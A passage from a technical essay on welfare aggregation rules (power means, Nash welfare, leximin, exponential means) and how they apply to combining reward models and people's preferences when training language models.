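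Other researchers now cite this result as a reason to consider only power means. For example, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues cite it in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, where they try to infer a policy maker's welfare function from past decisions. They give monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance as examples of the axioms behind the result. These three are the easiest to accept, but they also allow rules that weight people by rank. The independence axiom, which excludes those rules, is more disputable.

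### Optional axioms at the extremes

The theorem still allows every finite exponent up to 1. Cousins offers further axioms that narrow the range, most of which concern cases where someone's utility is zero or enormous.

| Optional axiom | Requirement | Exponents left, given p ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity at zero | Any gain raises welfare, even if someone has zero utility | 0 < p ≤ 1 |
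| Zero barrier | Welfare approaches zero as any one utility approaches zero | p ≤ 0 |
| Finite ceiling | Welfare stays bounded as any one utility grows without limit | p < 0 |
| No ceiling | Welfare grows without limit as any one utility does, if the others are positive | 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 |
| Strict transfers | Every equalizing transfer raises welfare, if all utilities are positive | p < 1, excluding the minimum |

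Only negative exponents give a finite ceiling, and they all give a zero barrier too. The strict transfers axiom rules out the minimum, because a transfer between two people who are both above the lowest utility leaves the minimum unchanged.

A continuous welfare function cannot have both a zero barrier and strict monotonicity at zero, whether or not it is a power mean. If welfare approaches zero whenever one person's utility does, whatever the others have, then by continuity every list containing a zero has zero welfare. Raising the others' utilities then leaves welfare at zero, which violates strict monotonicity.

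*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language model assistants, combines a welfare score U for the user with a score L for the model. It requires that welfare rise whenever one score rises and the other does not fall, and that welfare be zero whenever either score is zero. The function it adopts, the geometric mean √(UL) (p = 0), meets the second requirement but fails the first, because raising one score while the other is zero leaves welfare at zero. The harmonic mean also meets the second requirement, so that requirement alone does not determine the choice of p = 0. *GTAlign* chooses it partly because the function is suitable for optimization.

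Independence also fails at zero for these exponents. The geometric mean ranks (0, 1) and (0, 2) equally but ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1). The first person is unconcerned in both comparisons, yet their level determines whether the second person's gain counts.

### The utility monster and the person at zero

The case for a barrier or a ceiling starts from an objection to utilitarianism that the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974. He described a "utility monster" that gets far more utility out of resources than anyone else, so a utilitarian must apparently give it everything.

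Suppose an ordinary person and the monster divide 10 units of food. The person gets 1 point of utility from each unit and the monster gets 1,000. The average is highest if the monster eats all 10. At p = 0.5 the person receives only 0.01 units, so a moderate concern for the worse off hardly helps. The geometric mean splits the food equally, the harmonic mean gives the person 9.7 units, and the minimum gives the person 9.99. The result changes greatly around p = 0, where the barrier begins.

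But the monster could instead be an ordinary person, and the other person a patient who needs 1,000 times as much food to gain the same benefit. The harmonic mean then gives 97% of the food to the patient, who gets very little out of it. Many people would want to help the patient a good deal, but perhaps not that much. A power mean treats both cases the same because its only inputs are the utilities.

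A harder problem is that, for every exponent at or below 0, all outcomes that leave someone at zero are tied. If no drug can lift one of four patients above zero, a drug that would greatly help the other three is ranked no higher than a useless drug. This zero barrier is most plausible when zero stands for a disaster we could prevent, and least plausible when somebody will be at zero whatever we do.

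One can break the tie by ranking such lists as if the fourth patient had some tiny positive utility. For the geometric mean, this amounts to preferring the list with fewer people at zero and, if the counts are equal, comparing the products of the others' utilities. This restores monotonicity but violates continuity, because (0.5, ε) beats (1, 0) for every positive ε but loses to it at ε = 0.

The finite ceiling seems reasonable when the quantity being averaged is people's power and the fear is that very few people will end up with it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining measures of each human's power so that an AI system does not disempower anyone. Besides the Pigou–Dalton principle, it adopts a "limited trade-off" axiom, under which some losses of power for one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Among power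 means, this requires a negative exponent. Under the harmonic mean, for example, if one of two equally powerful people loses half their power, no increase for the other restores the original mean. The ceiling is much less obviously right for ordinary benefits, such as the quality of an answer.

### Separate units and Nash welfare

Common-scale invariance lets us change everyone's unit together. One might also want to let each person's unit change separately, because nothing in people's behaviour seems to show whether one person's "8 out of 10" represents as much well-being as another's.

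The average fails this test. It ranks (3, 9) above (4, 6), because their averages are 6 and 5. If we express the first person's utility in a unit a tenth as large, the lists become (30, 9) and (40, 6), and their averages become 19.5 and 23, which reverses the ranking. The product ranks the first list higher in both cases, with 27 against 24 before the change and 270 against 240 after it.

Nash welfare is the only symmetric and monotonic rule whose ranking stays the same when we change the units of each person's utility. For example, (3, 8) and (4, 6) both have a product of 24. Dividing the first person's utility by 3 and the second person's by 6 gives (1, 4/3) and (4/3, 1), which tie by symmetry. Changing units cannot affect the ranking, so the original lists must also tie. With more people, we sort each list, divide both entries in each position by the smaller one, and repeat until both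 lists contain only ones. Lists with equal products therefore tie, and monotonicity ranks a higher product above a lower one. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit the additive version of this argument, which leads to the utilitarian sum, to the mathematician John Milnor. Taking logarithms turns the product version into the additive one.

In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave an axiomatic case for Nash welfare, measuring each person's utility relative to a state that is among the worst for everyone. Their case relies on a variant of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Cousins's framework, that axiom is equivalent to having a zero barrier and no ceiling together, which only the exponent p = 0 allows.

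The argument from units removes one of the usual reasons for liking Nash welfare. If each person's utility has its own unit, it makes no sense to say that one person is worse off than another, because a change of unit can reverse the comparison. Nash welfare still ranks (5, 5) above (2, 8), but its defender can no longer say that this is because the first list is more equal. The rule simply treats halving anyone's utility as equally serious. The geometric mean gave the monster exactly half the food because it treats multiplying one person's utility by 1,000 as only a change of unit.

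The axiom still allows some comparisons between people, because everyone's utility must have a meaningful zero, such as the worst possible outcome for that person. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if each person's zero could move separately too, symmetry would make all lists tie.

### The minimum and leximin

The minimum is missing from Cousins's theorem because it violates monotonicity. It gives (3, 8, 8) and (3, 5, 5) the same value, even though two people are better off in the first list and nobody is worse off. The power mean is higher for the first list at every finite p, but the difference shrinks to zero as p approaches −∞. At p = −10, the two means are 3.348 and 3.344. The minimum still satisfies the weak Pareto principle, since the lowest utility must rise if everyone's does.

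The minimum also violates independence. For two people, it ranks utilities of (6, 6) above (5, 9). But if we add a third person whose utility is 2 in both outcomes, the outcomes tie.

Leximin avoids both failures. It compares the lowest utilities first, moves to the second lowest if those are equal, and continues until it finds a difference. It therefore ranks (3, 8, 8) above (3, 5, 5), and when the worst-off person is unconcerned, the other people's utilities decide the ranking.

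The repair makes the ranking discontinuous. The list (3 + ε, 5, 5) beats (3, 8, 8) for every positive ε but loses at ε = 0, so a tiny error in measuring the worst-off person's utility can outweigh large gains for everyone else. Also, no formula can reproduce leximin's ranking by giving every list a real number. Best-of-n could still use leximin, but reinforcement learning would need a numerical approximation, such as a power mean with a strongly negative exponent.

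In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond proposed an axiom that leads to leximin. It resembles the Pigou–Dalton principle but allows the better-off person's loss to be any size relative to the worse-off person's gain. Together with monotonicity, it makes (2, 3) better than (1, 100), even though one person gains only 1 and the other loses 97. Hammond's axiom makes (1.5, 2.5) at least as good as (1, 100), because the worse-off person gains and still does not overtake the other, and monotonicity makes (2, 3) better than (1.5, 2.5).

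Leximin can accept a loss of 97 for one person in exchange for a gain of 1 for someone worse off. Most people would hesitate at this trade, but d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey helps explain when one might not. Suppose we can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. The sizes of the gain and the loss then have no meaning, and for three or more people, leximin is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, independence, and very mild conditions of symmetry and equity. If we can compare the sizes of gains and losses, even roughly, we have information that leximin ignores.

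### Weights by rank

Some economists reject independence because they think a person's claim depends on how many others are worse off. The generalized Gini family, which John Weymark introduced in 1981, puts this idea into a formula. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest, as u_(1) ≤ … ≤ u_(n), and take

W(u) = λ_1 u_(1) + λ_2 u_(2) + … + λ_n u_(n), with λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_n ≥ 0 and λ_1 > 0.

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on λ_1 gives the minimum. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use a member of this family in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to train agents that must serve several users or objectives at once. They choose it because positive, strictly decreasing weights guarantee monotonicity, symmetry and the strict transfer principle. The ranking also stays the same if everyone's utility rises by the same amount,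 and utilities can be negative.

The member of the family that corresponds to the Gini index of inequality has weights proportional to 7, 5, 3 and 1 for four people, with 7 for the worst off. It gives (10, 10, 10, 1) a welfare of 6.06, (6, 6, 6, 6) a welfare of 6, and (8, 8, 8, 3) a welfare of 5.81. No power mean ranks the three lists in that order, because as the exponent falls, (10, 10, 10, 1) drops below both of the others before (8, 8, 8, 3) drops below (6, 6, 6, 6).

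To see the conflict with independence, consider three people with weights proportional to 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. A choice gives the first two people either (4, 8) or (5, 6) and doesn't affect the third. If the third person has 10, the weighted totals are 54 for the first option and 53 for the second. If the third person has 1, the totals are 25 and 26. The amount the third person has therefore changes which option has the higher total, even though the choice doesn't affect them. This happens because it changes the ranks of the other two. When the third person has 10, the other two hold the lowest ranks, with weights of 5 and 3. When the third person has 1, they move up to weights of 3 and 1, so the worse off of the two has three times the weight of the other, up from 5/3 times.

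Whether this is a defect depends on what is bad about inequality. A prioritarian, who thinks benefits matter more the worse off a person is in absolute terms, has no reason to care about the third person's level, so power means suit this view. But that level matters to an egalitarian who objects to some people having less than others, because changing it changes the others' relative positions. The egalitarian can still keep part of the independence axiom by applying it only when the change leaves everybody's rank the same, as in results by Udo Ebert that d'Aspremont and Gevers report. Together with common-scale invariance and the transfer principle, this restricted axiom leads to formulas that raise utilities to a power and then weight them by rank.

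For an ensemble of reward models, independence is hard to defend on either view. Suppose the first two of three models score one response (2, 8) and another (5, 5), and the third gives both responses the same score. The third model's score is still evidence about which of the other two to believe. If it is 8, it supports the model that gave the first response an 8, and the first response looks better. If it is 2, the first response looks worse. The median of the three scores gives the same rankings, with 8 against 5 in the first case and 2 against 5 in the second. A power mean with any exponent ranks the two responses the same way in both cases.

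### The utilitarian's reply

Utilitarians can accept the Pigou–Dalton principle as it stands, because a transfer of utility leaves the average unchanged. They object to the strict version, which excludes p = 1, because they see no reason why the result should be better when one person gains exactly as much as another loses.

The usual argument for a low exponent is that a benefit does more for someone who has little, but averaging utilities already accounts for this when the benefit is money. Suppose utility is the square root of income, and one person earns four times as much as another. A dollar then adds twice as much utility for the poorer person, so a utilitarian would approve a small transfer to them even if almost half of it were lost. As Blackorby and colleagues note, indifference to how utility is distributed does not imply indifference to income inequality or to special needs. The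 utilitarian therefore suspects that a low exponent counts the poorer person's greater need twice, first in measuring the gains and again in combining them. John Harsanyi's theorem gives utilitarians a further argument, based on decisions under risk.

The prioritarian can reply that there is no double counting, because even when two benefits are correctly measured as equal, the one that goes to the worse-off person matters more. This is a moral disagreement, and the strict transfer axiom cannot resolve it because the axiom assumes the prioritarian's view.

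The dispute assumes that equal differences in utility represent equal benefits, but it is far from clear that going from 2 to 3 on a rating out of ten helps a person as much as going from 8 to 9. Averaging the square roots of the ratings ranks outcomes exactly as M_0.5 ranks them on the original ratings. Someone who prefers p = 0.5 may therefore be a prioritarian, or a utilitarian who thinks the rating scale understates differences near the bottom.

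## Zero points, units and the exponential mean

A power mean treats a score of 8 as twice a score of 4, and one person's 8 as equal to another's. The first comparison makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero, and the second only if everyone's scores share a zero and a unit. The axioms in the previous section assume both conditions. But a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, and so do utilities inferred from people's choices.

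### Adding 100 to every score

The geometric mean ranks C = (8, 8, 8, 3) first with 6.26, followed by B = (6, 6, 6, 6) with 6 and A = (10, 10, 10, 1) with 5.62. If we add 100 to all twelve scores, the geometric means become 107.68 for A, 106.73 for C and 106 for B. A moves from last place to first, although the difference between any two scores is the same as before.

This happens because power means depend on ratios, and adding 100 brings every ratio close to 1. A's lowest score goes from 10% to 92% of its other scores, so the geometric mean hardly penalizes A. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. If we subtract 2 from the original scores, C's geometric mean is 3.83 and B's is 4, so B beats C. A now has a negative score, so it has no geometric mean.

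On the original scale, C overtakes A when p falls below about 0.3, but after we add 100, p has to fall below about −15.5. We can therefore learn little about how cautious a rule is from its exponent until we know where the scale's zero is.

A common unit also matters because, as the argument for Nash welfare showed, only the geometric mean keeps its ranking when one scorer's unit changes and the others stay the same.

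### The free constant in a learned reward

Bradley–Terry training compares two responses to the same prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this leaves a free constant for every prompt. If r(x, y) fits the data, then so does

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

whatever the function C. Annotators never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, so nothing in the data determines these constants.

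Adding the constant C(x) does no harm when there is only one reward model. Best-of-n picks the same response with or without it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, adding C(x) multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by the same factor, and rescaling the weights into probabilities cancels that factor.

In an ensemble, however, each model can have its own constant. In the example below, three models score two responses to one prompt. We then add 10 to both of Model 1's scores and subtract 10 from both of Model 2's. This doesn't change any model's prediction about which response people will prefer.

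| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 1, shifted | Response 2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | −8 | −9 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | −8 | −9 |

The average ranks Response 1 higher both before and after the shift, because the constants add the same amount to both responses. The rankings by median and by minimum both reverse. After the shift, the minimum is always Model 2's score and the median is always Model 3's, so arbitrary constants determine which model's score is used. A variance penalty has the same weakness, since Response 1's variance exceeds Response 2's by 1.33 before the shift and by 8 after it.

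To fix the constants, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. The reward model then maximizes

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and η is a small positive number. Adding C to both scores leaves the first term alone and changes the sum inside the second by 2C. Since the first term is indifferent to C, even a tiny η is enough to settle it. The best constant for a prompt makes its training responses average zero.

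Models trained on the same pairs then share a zero, so the minimum or median of their scores is meaningful. But this zero is relative to the prompt. If annotators saw two terrible answers to one prompt and two excellent answers to another, both pairs average zero. Many scores are also negative, so a power mean still cannot combine them. Reward models trained on a separate label for each response, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't have an arbitrary zero, because the labels determine the scores themselves and not only the differences between them.

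### Translation independence

A rule for combining rewards could avoid relying on a zero by replacing common-scale invariance with translation independence, which requires the ranking to survive adding the same number c to every score:

W(r_1, …, r_n) ≥ W(s_1, …, s_n) exactly when W(r_1 + c, …, r_n + c) ≥ W(s_1 + c, …, s_n + c).

The derivation follows the same steps as for the power mean. The welfare ranking of lists still depends on a sum g(r_1) + … + g(r_n), but translation independence now requires g(x + c) = a(c) g(x) + b(c). Differentiating with respect to x gives g′(x + c) = a(c) g′(x), so g′(x + c) equals g′(x) g′(c) up to a constant factor. Only exponentials have this property, so g′(x) is proportional to exp(αx) for some number α. Integrating gives g, and the exponential mean is the score that, repeated n times, would be as good as the original list.

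Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use this rule to combine reward models fitted to different people:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) log[(1/N) Σ exp(α r_i)] for α ≠ 0, and Agg_0(r) = (1/N) Σ r_i.

The exponential mean tends to the minimum as α goes to minus infinity and to the maximum as α goes to plus infinity. The Pigou–Dalton principle, also one of the axioms, excludes positive α. Negative rewards cause no difficulty, because exp(αr) is always positive.

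| α | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 7.75 | 6 | 6.75 | A |
| −0.1 | 6.89 | 6 | 6.50 | A |
| −0.2 | 5.92 | 6 | 6.21 | C |
| −0.3 | 5.01 | 6 | 5.91 | B |
| −1 | 2.39 | 6 | 4.37 | B |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 6 | 3 | B |

With the exponential mean, adding 100 to every score adds exactly 100 to every entry, so the winners stay the same. A power mean approaches the exponential mean when zero is very far below the scores. If c is large, (1 + r/c)^(αc) is close to exp(αr), so the power mean of the scores r + c with exponent αc is close to c + Agg_α(r). Under the exponential mean, C overtakes A at α ≈ −0.157, which explains why C overtook A under the power mean only at an exponent of about −15.5 after we added 100.

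The shift has to be the same for everybody. Park and colleagues state the axiom in their appendix with a separate shift for each person, but the exponential mean does not satisfy that version. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if each person's zero can move separately, the only continuous and monotonic rules are weighted sums. In an ensemble, each model has its own free constant, so these constants still need to be fixed first when an exponential mean replaces a power mean. If nobody has fixed them, the average (perhaps with weights) is the only safe choice.

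### The exponential mean as a power mean

The exponential mean of the rewards r is the logarithm of the power mean of exp(r), with α as the exponent. To prove it for α ≠ 0, substitute exp(r_i) for the scores in the power mean:

M_α(exp(r)) = (Σ w_i exp(r_i)^α)^(1/α) = (Σ w_i exp(α r_i))^(1/α).

The logarithm of the power mean of the values exp(r_i) is (1/α) log Σ w_i exp(α r_i), which is the exponential mean of the r_i with weights w_i. At α = 0, the power mean is the product of exp(w_i r_i), and its logarithm is the weighted average Σ w_i r_i.

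Adding c to every reward multiplies every exp(r_i) by exp(c), so translation independence for rewards is common-scale invariance for their exponentials. Other properties carry over in the same way. For negative α, the exponential mean of n equally weighted scores exceeds the minimum by at most (log n)/|α|, which is 0.16 points for five models at α = −10. Marginal weights depend on the differences between scores instead of their ratios. If two scores have equal weights and one is d points lower, a small increase in the lower score raises the mean exp(|α|d) times as much as the same increase in the higher one. At α = −0.2, A's lowest score therefore counts about six times as much as each of its others, compared with ten times under the geometric mean.

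The identity also shows that a rule's exponent depends on what we apply it to. The ordinary average of rewards r (exponent 1) is the logarithm of the geometric mean of exp(r) (exponent 0). Maximizing average reward, as a utilitarian would, is therefore the same as maximizing Nash welfare with exp(r) as the utility.

Exponentials of rewards have a natural meaning in the Plackett–Luce model of preferences, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several responses. Person i picks response a with probability exp(r_i(a)) / Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of exp(r_i) over the available responses. In Theorem 4.3, Park and colleagues state that pooling these probabilities with a power mean and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result as taking the exponential mean of the rewards. They assume in the proof that Z_i is the same for everyone, which brings back the problem of the common zero.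 They justify this by supposing that everyone's rewards have the same bound, but a shared bound doesn't make the Z_i equal. For example, the rewards (0, 1) and (0, 5) share a lower bound of 0, but their values of Z are about 3.7 and 149. The theorem doesn't need this assumption at α = 0, because the Z_i cancel in the rescaling.

### What the exponential mean gives up

With the exponential mean, we can choose the zero point freely, but we have to fix the unit. At α = −0.2, C wins on scores out of 10. If we express the same scores out of 100 and keep α = −0.2, B wins, because this is equivalent to using α = −2 on the old scale. Anyone who multiplies the rewards by some factor has to divide α by the same factor.

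Bradley–Terry rewards do have a unit, since a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of winning. But the size of the leads depends on how consistent the labels are. If we randomly flip a quarter of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did in one of their datasets, a response that used to beat another in 95% of comparisons now beats it in 73%. Its lead shrinks from three points to about one, and no lead can exceed 1.1 points. An α tuned on clean labels would then be too close to zero, so the rule would behave more like the average.

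For the ranking to be independent of both the common zero and the common unit, g would have to be both a power and an exponential. With the other axioms unchanged, only the average meets this requirement. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that the whole generalized Gini family remains if we apply the independence axiom only when everyone's rank stays the same. This family is an attractive option for an ensemble whose constants are already fixed.

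The exponential mean also offers weaker protection near zero. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) considers two people, Ana and Ben, who start with equal incomes, and asks how low Ana's income could go in an equally good distribution if Ben's can be as high as we like. Under the harmonic mean, Ana always keeps at least half. Under an exponential mean with negative α, she can lose up to (log 2)/|α|, which is about 3.5 at α = −0.2. If she starts with 10, she keeps at least 6.5, but if she starts with 3, she may lose everything. A more negative α reduces the possible loss, but a sufficiently poor person can still lose everything. This happens because the exponential rule, which economists call Kolm–Pollak, doesn't depend on where zero lies. If zero means destitution, a rule for incomes should probably take zero into account.

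### Measuring rewards from a reference response

We can also give rewards a meaningful zero by measuring them from a chosen response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of this is

s(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

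The free constant C(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. It cancels separately for each reward model, so the models' constants do not have to match.

Wang and colleagues want a policy that responds as the starting model does when its response is good. That policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · s(x, y), where s is the probability that the response is good. s can also be raised to a power to control how strongly the policy favours good responses. Training with a KL penalty gives π_ref(y | x) · exp(u/τ), so the two match if the reward is u = log s. They therefore replace the raw reward with log σ(r − r_ref).

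This transformation barely changes scores far below the reference, apart from shifting them by a constant, and flattens those far above it. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. With raw rewards and τ = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, although people would hardly notice the difference if the reference is already good. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

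With several reward models, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards. If s_i is the probability for model i, then

Σ log s_i = log(s_1 × … × s_n) = n log M_0(s).

The sum therefore ranks responses by the geometric mean of their probabilities of being good. If one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, the product is 0.81. A response with chances of 45% and 99% has a product of about 0.45. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both responses, so they would tie if ranked by that total.

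If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the response, their product is the probability that the response is good on every property, so it acts like a logical AND. Independence is a reasonable first approximation for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it makes little sense for an ensemble whose members all estimate the same quality. If five models each give a response a 90% chance of being good, the product is 59%, even though the five scores may be one estimate repeated. We can still rank responses by the geometric mean, but we need a different justification for doing so.

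To test the method, Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's datasets of human preferences for helpfulness (44,000 comparisons) and harmlessness (42,000). They trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on half of the data, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model for 20,000 steps at various strengths of the KL penalty. They judged the results with a larger reward model. When combining both rewards, they counted a win only if a response beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards.

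The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 responses. The advantage was already visible when the policy had moved only a little. Overoptimization has hardly begun at that point, so Wang and colleagues attribute the early advantage to the AND effect. The advantage grew when the policy moved further and the baseline deteriorated. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. In experiments with a single reward, Wang and colleagues also asked a larger PaLM 2 model which response was better, and it too favoured the transformation.

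They also tested each half of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because the reference reward is constant for each prompt and cancels in the KL-penalized objective. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw reward. The effect of a nonlinear transformation depends on where zero is, and the zero of an untreated Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary.

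### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, which economists impose on the utility of consuming a good. More of the good always helps, but each extra unit helps less. The benefit of an extra unit is unlimited when one has nothing and vanishes when one has an infinite amount. A standard function with this shape is

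U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1.

Adding up this function over several scores ranks them exactly as a power mean with p = 1 − γ does. Since rewards can be negative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues use it only above a threshold T and continue with a straight line below:

reward = U(r − T + 1) if r > T, and b · (r − T) if r ≤ T.

The slope is b everywhere below the threshold, so the transformation doesn't satisfy the condition of unlimited benefit near the bottom.

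In their experiment, the policy and two reward models all started from Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. After searching over a few settings, they chose b = 2, γ = 1 and T = 0. Below the threshold, one point of harmlessness was therefore worth two points of helpfulness, so enough helpfulness could still make up for severe harmfulness. The baseline was the plain sum of the two rewards. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model compared the responses on test sets of about 2,000 prompts.

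The table gives each version's share of wins against the baseline, leaving out ties, which were common.

| Setting | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation (b = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (b = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening above the threshold (b = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

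The 75% looks less impressive once we include ties. The judge rated the transformed model more harmless in about 34% of comparisons and the baseline more harmless in about 11%.

The version without flattening does nearly as well overall, scoring somewhat lower on harmlessness and higher on helpfulness. It only doubles negative harmlessness rewards, so most of the benefit may not come from the curve borrowed from economics. Removing the extra penalty made the model evade questions, which is odd because a lighter penalty for harm should reduce the incentive to evade.

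The baseline was also weak. Its answer to a question about hot dog toppings included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice. Wang and colleagues tried several weightings for their baseline and used the best one, and a similar search here might have narrowed the gap.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a threshold of zero for every prompt and consider this more principled than Wang and colleagues' threshold, which depends on the prompt. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the free constant is a reason to prefer the prompt-dependent threshold. A fixed threshold can still work if a trained model's constants happen to vary little between prompts, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

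### Choosing a zero for people

When the scores are people's utilities, the choice of zero is partly a moral one. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining uses a disagreement point d, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's gains over it:

(u_1 − d_1) × … × (u_n − d_n).

Changing a person's zero shifts u_i and d_i equally, so u_i − d_i stays the same. Changing the person's unit multiplies every product by the same factor. The ranking therefore doesn't change, even if each person's zero and unit are changed separately. However, as d’Aspremont and Gevers note, the ranking covers only outcomes that leave everybody better off than at the disagreement point.

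The choice of this point can decide which response wins. Suppose one response gives two people utilities of (10, 4) and another gives them (6, 6). Measured from (0, 0), the products are 40 and 36, so the first response wins. If the second person would have 3 without an agreement, the products are 10 and 18, and the second response wins. The person with the better fallback gets the response they prefer. That is realistic in a negotiation but doubtful as a principle for a language model that serves the public, since some people may have a good fallback only because they were better off to begin with.

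It's also unclear what disagreement would mean for a language model. It could be a refusal or the starting model's usual response. Park and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhong and colleagues to use each person's minimum reward instead. This avoids imagining a negotiation, but it makes the ranking depend on which bad responses are on the list. In the example, suppose the list also contains a response with utilities (0, 3). The minimums are then 0 and 3, and (6, 6) wins. If we add another response with utilities (2, 0), which is worse for both people than either (10, 4) or (6, 6), the second person's minimum drops to 0 and (10, 4) wins.

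### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Neither a disagreement point nor a set of Bradley–Terry utilities shows who is worse off. In Bradley–Terry utilities, each person's zero is arbitrary, and the differences between a person's utilities measure how consistently they choose, not how much they care. For example, a person who reliably picks the shorter of two answers, but hardly minds which one they get, has large differences in utility.

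d’Aspremont and Gevers organize welfare rules by the changes of scale that leave their rankings alone. With continuity, monotonicity, symmetry and independence, the possibilities are as follows.

| Change that must not affect the ranking | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The same change of unit for everyone | Power means (positive utilities) |
| The same shift of zero for everyone | Exponential means |
| Both of these | The average |
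| A separate shift of zero for each person | The average |
| A separate change of unit for each person | The geometric mean (positive utilities) |
| Separate changes of both | None |

The less we can compare between people, the fewer rules we can use. A power mean with an exponent other than 0 or 1 requires a common unit and a meaningful zero for everyone, and we can't infer either from people's choices alone.

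The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that we might compare people through what he called extended sympathy, by judging whether it is better to be oneself in one situation or somebody else in another. John Harsanyi thought that such judgements would agree if people set aside their personal characteristics, because everyone shares the same basic preferences. d’Aspremont and Gevers are sceptical and call these shared preferences a "Holy Grail". We could instead measure something more public, such as people's access to basic goods. This makes comparison easier, but the measure may not capture what matters to each person.

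### Standardizing and calibrating scores

A common shortcut is to standardize each scorer's scores, either by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, or by rescaling their range to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling gives every scorer the same minimum and maximum, so their original zeros and units no longer matter. Welfare economists have studied the sum of these rescaled scores under the name relative utilitarianism.

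But the new scale depends on which alternatives are listed. Arrow objected that adding an option everybody considers the worst could change the ranking of the top options. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this matters less if the list always includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person. For language models, the list is usually a handful of sampled responses, so Arrow's objection matters.

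Standardizing also removes differences in strength that we may want to keep. Suppose one reward model scores responses A and B 0.1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 5. The first model gives A only a 52% chance of being preferred, while the second gives B more than 99%. Rescaling turns these scores into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the responses tie. If the scores belong to two people, rescaling gives a weak preference as much weight as a strong one, which one might defend as equal treatment. For reward models, it mostly amplifies noise.

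Calibration checks a reward model's scores against people's preferences. If the model gives some responses an 80% chance of beating a reference, people should prefer about 80% of them to the reference. If people prefer only 65%, the model is overconfident, and we can shrink its scores until its predictions match people's preferences. Models calibrated against the same reference share a zero and a unit, so we can compare their scores.

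Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take the unit from predicted choices, as in calibration, but for helpfulness the reference is a percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, as in standardizing. With a single reward, they used the 85th percentile, estimated from 64 sampled responses. A response can therefore count as good on a prompt where all the samples are poor. For harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, which gives the zero a much clearer meaning.

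Calibrating people's utilities improves predictions of their choices, but it doesn't make their welfare comparable. Two people may each be 90% likely to prefer an answer over a refusal, while one needs the answer for a medical decision and the other is only curious.

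## Combining before or after averaging over chance

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce a response that suits one person or one that suits another. Evaluating a policy therefore means averaging over chance as well as combining people's scores. The order of these two steps matters for every exponent except 1, which gives the ordinary average.

Suppose one policy flips a coin between a response that gives two people utilities (1, 9) and one that gives them (9, 1). A second policy always gives a response with utilities (4, 4). Each person expects 5 from the flip and 4 from the second policy, so both prefer the flip. The geometric mean is higher for the flip only if we average over chance before combining the two people's utilities.

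| Option | Average | Geometric mean of each outcome, then averaged over chance | Geometric mean of each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) for certain | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between (1, 9) and (9, 1) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

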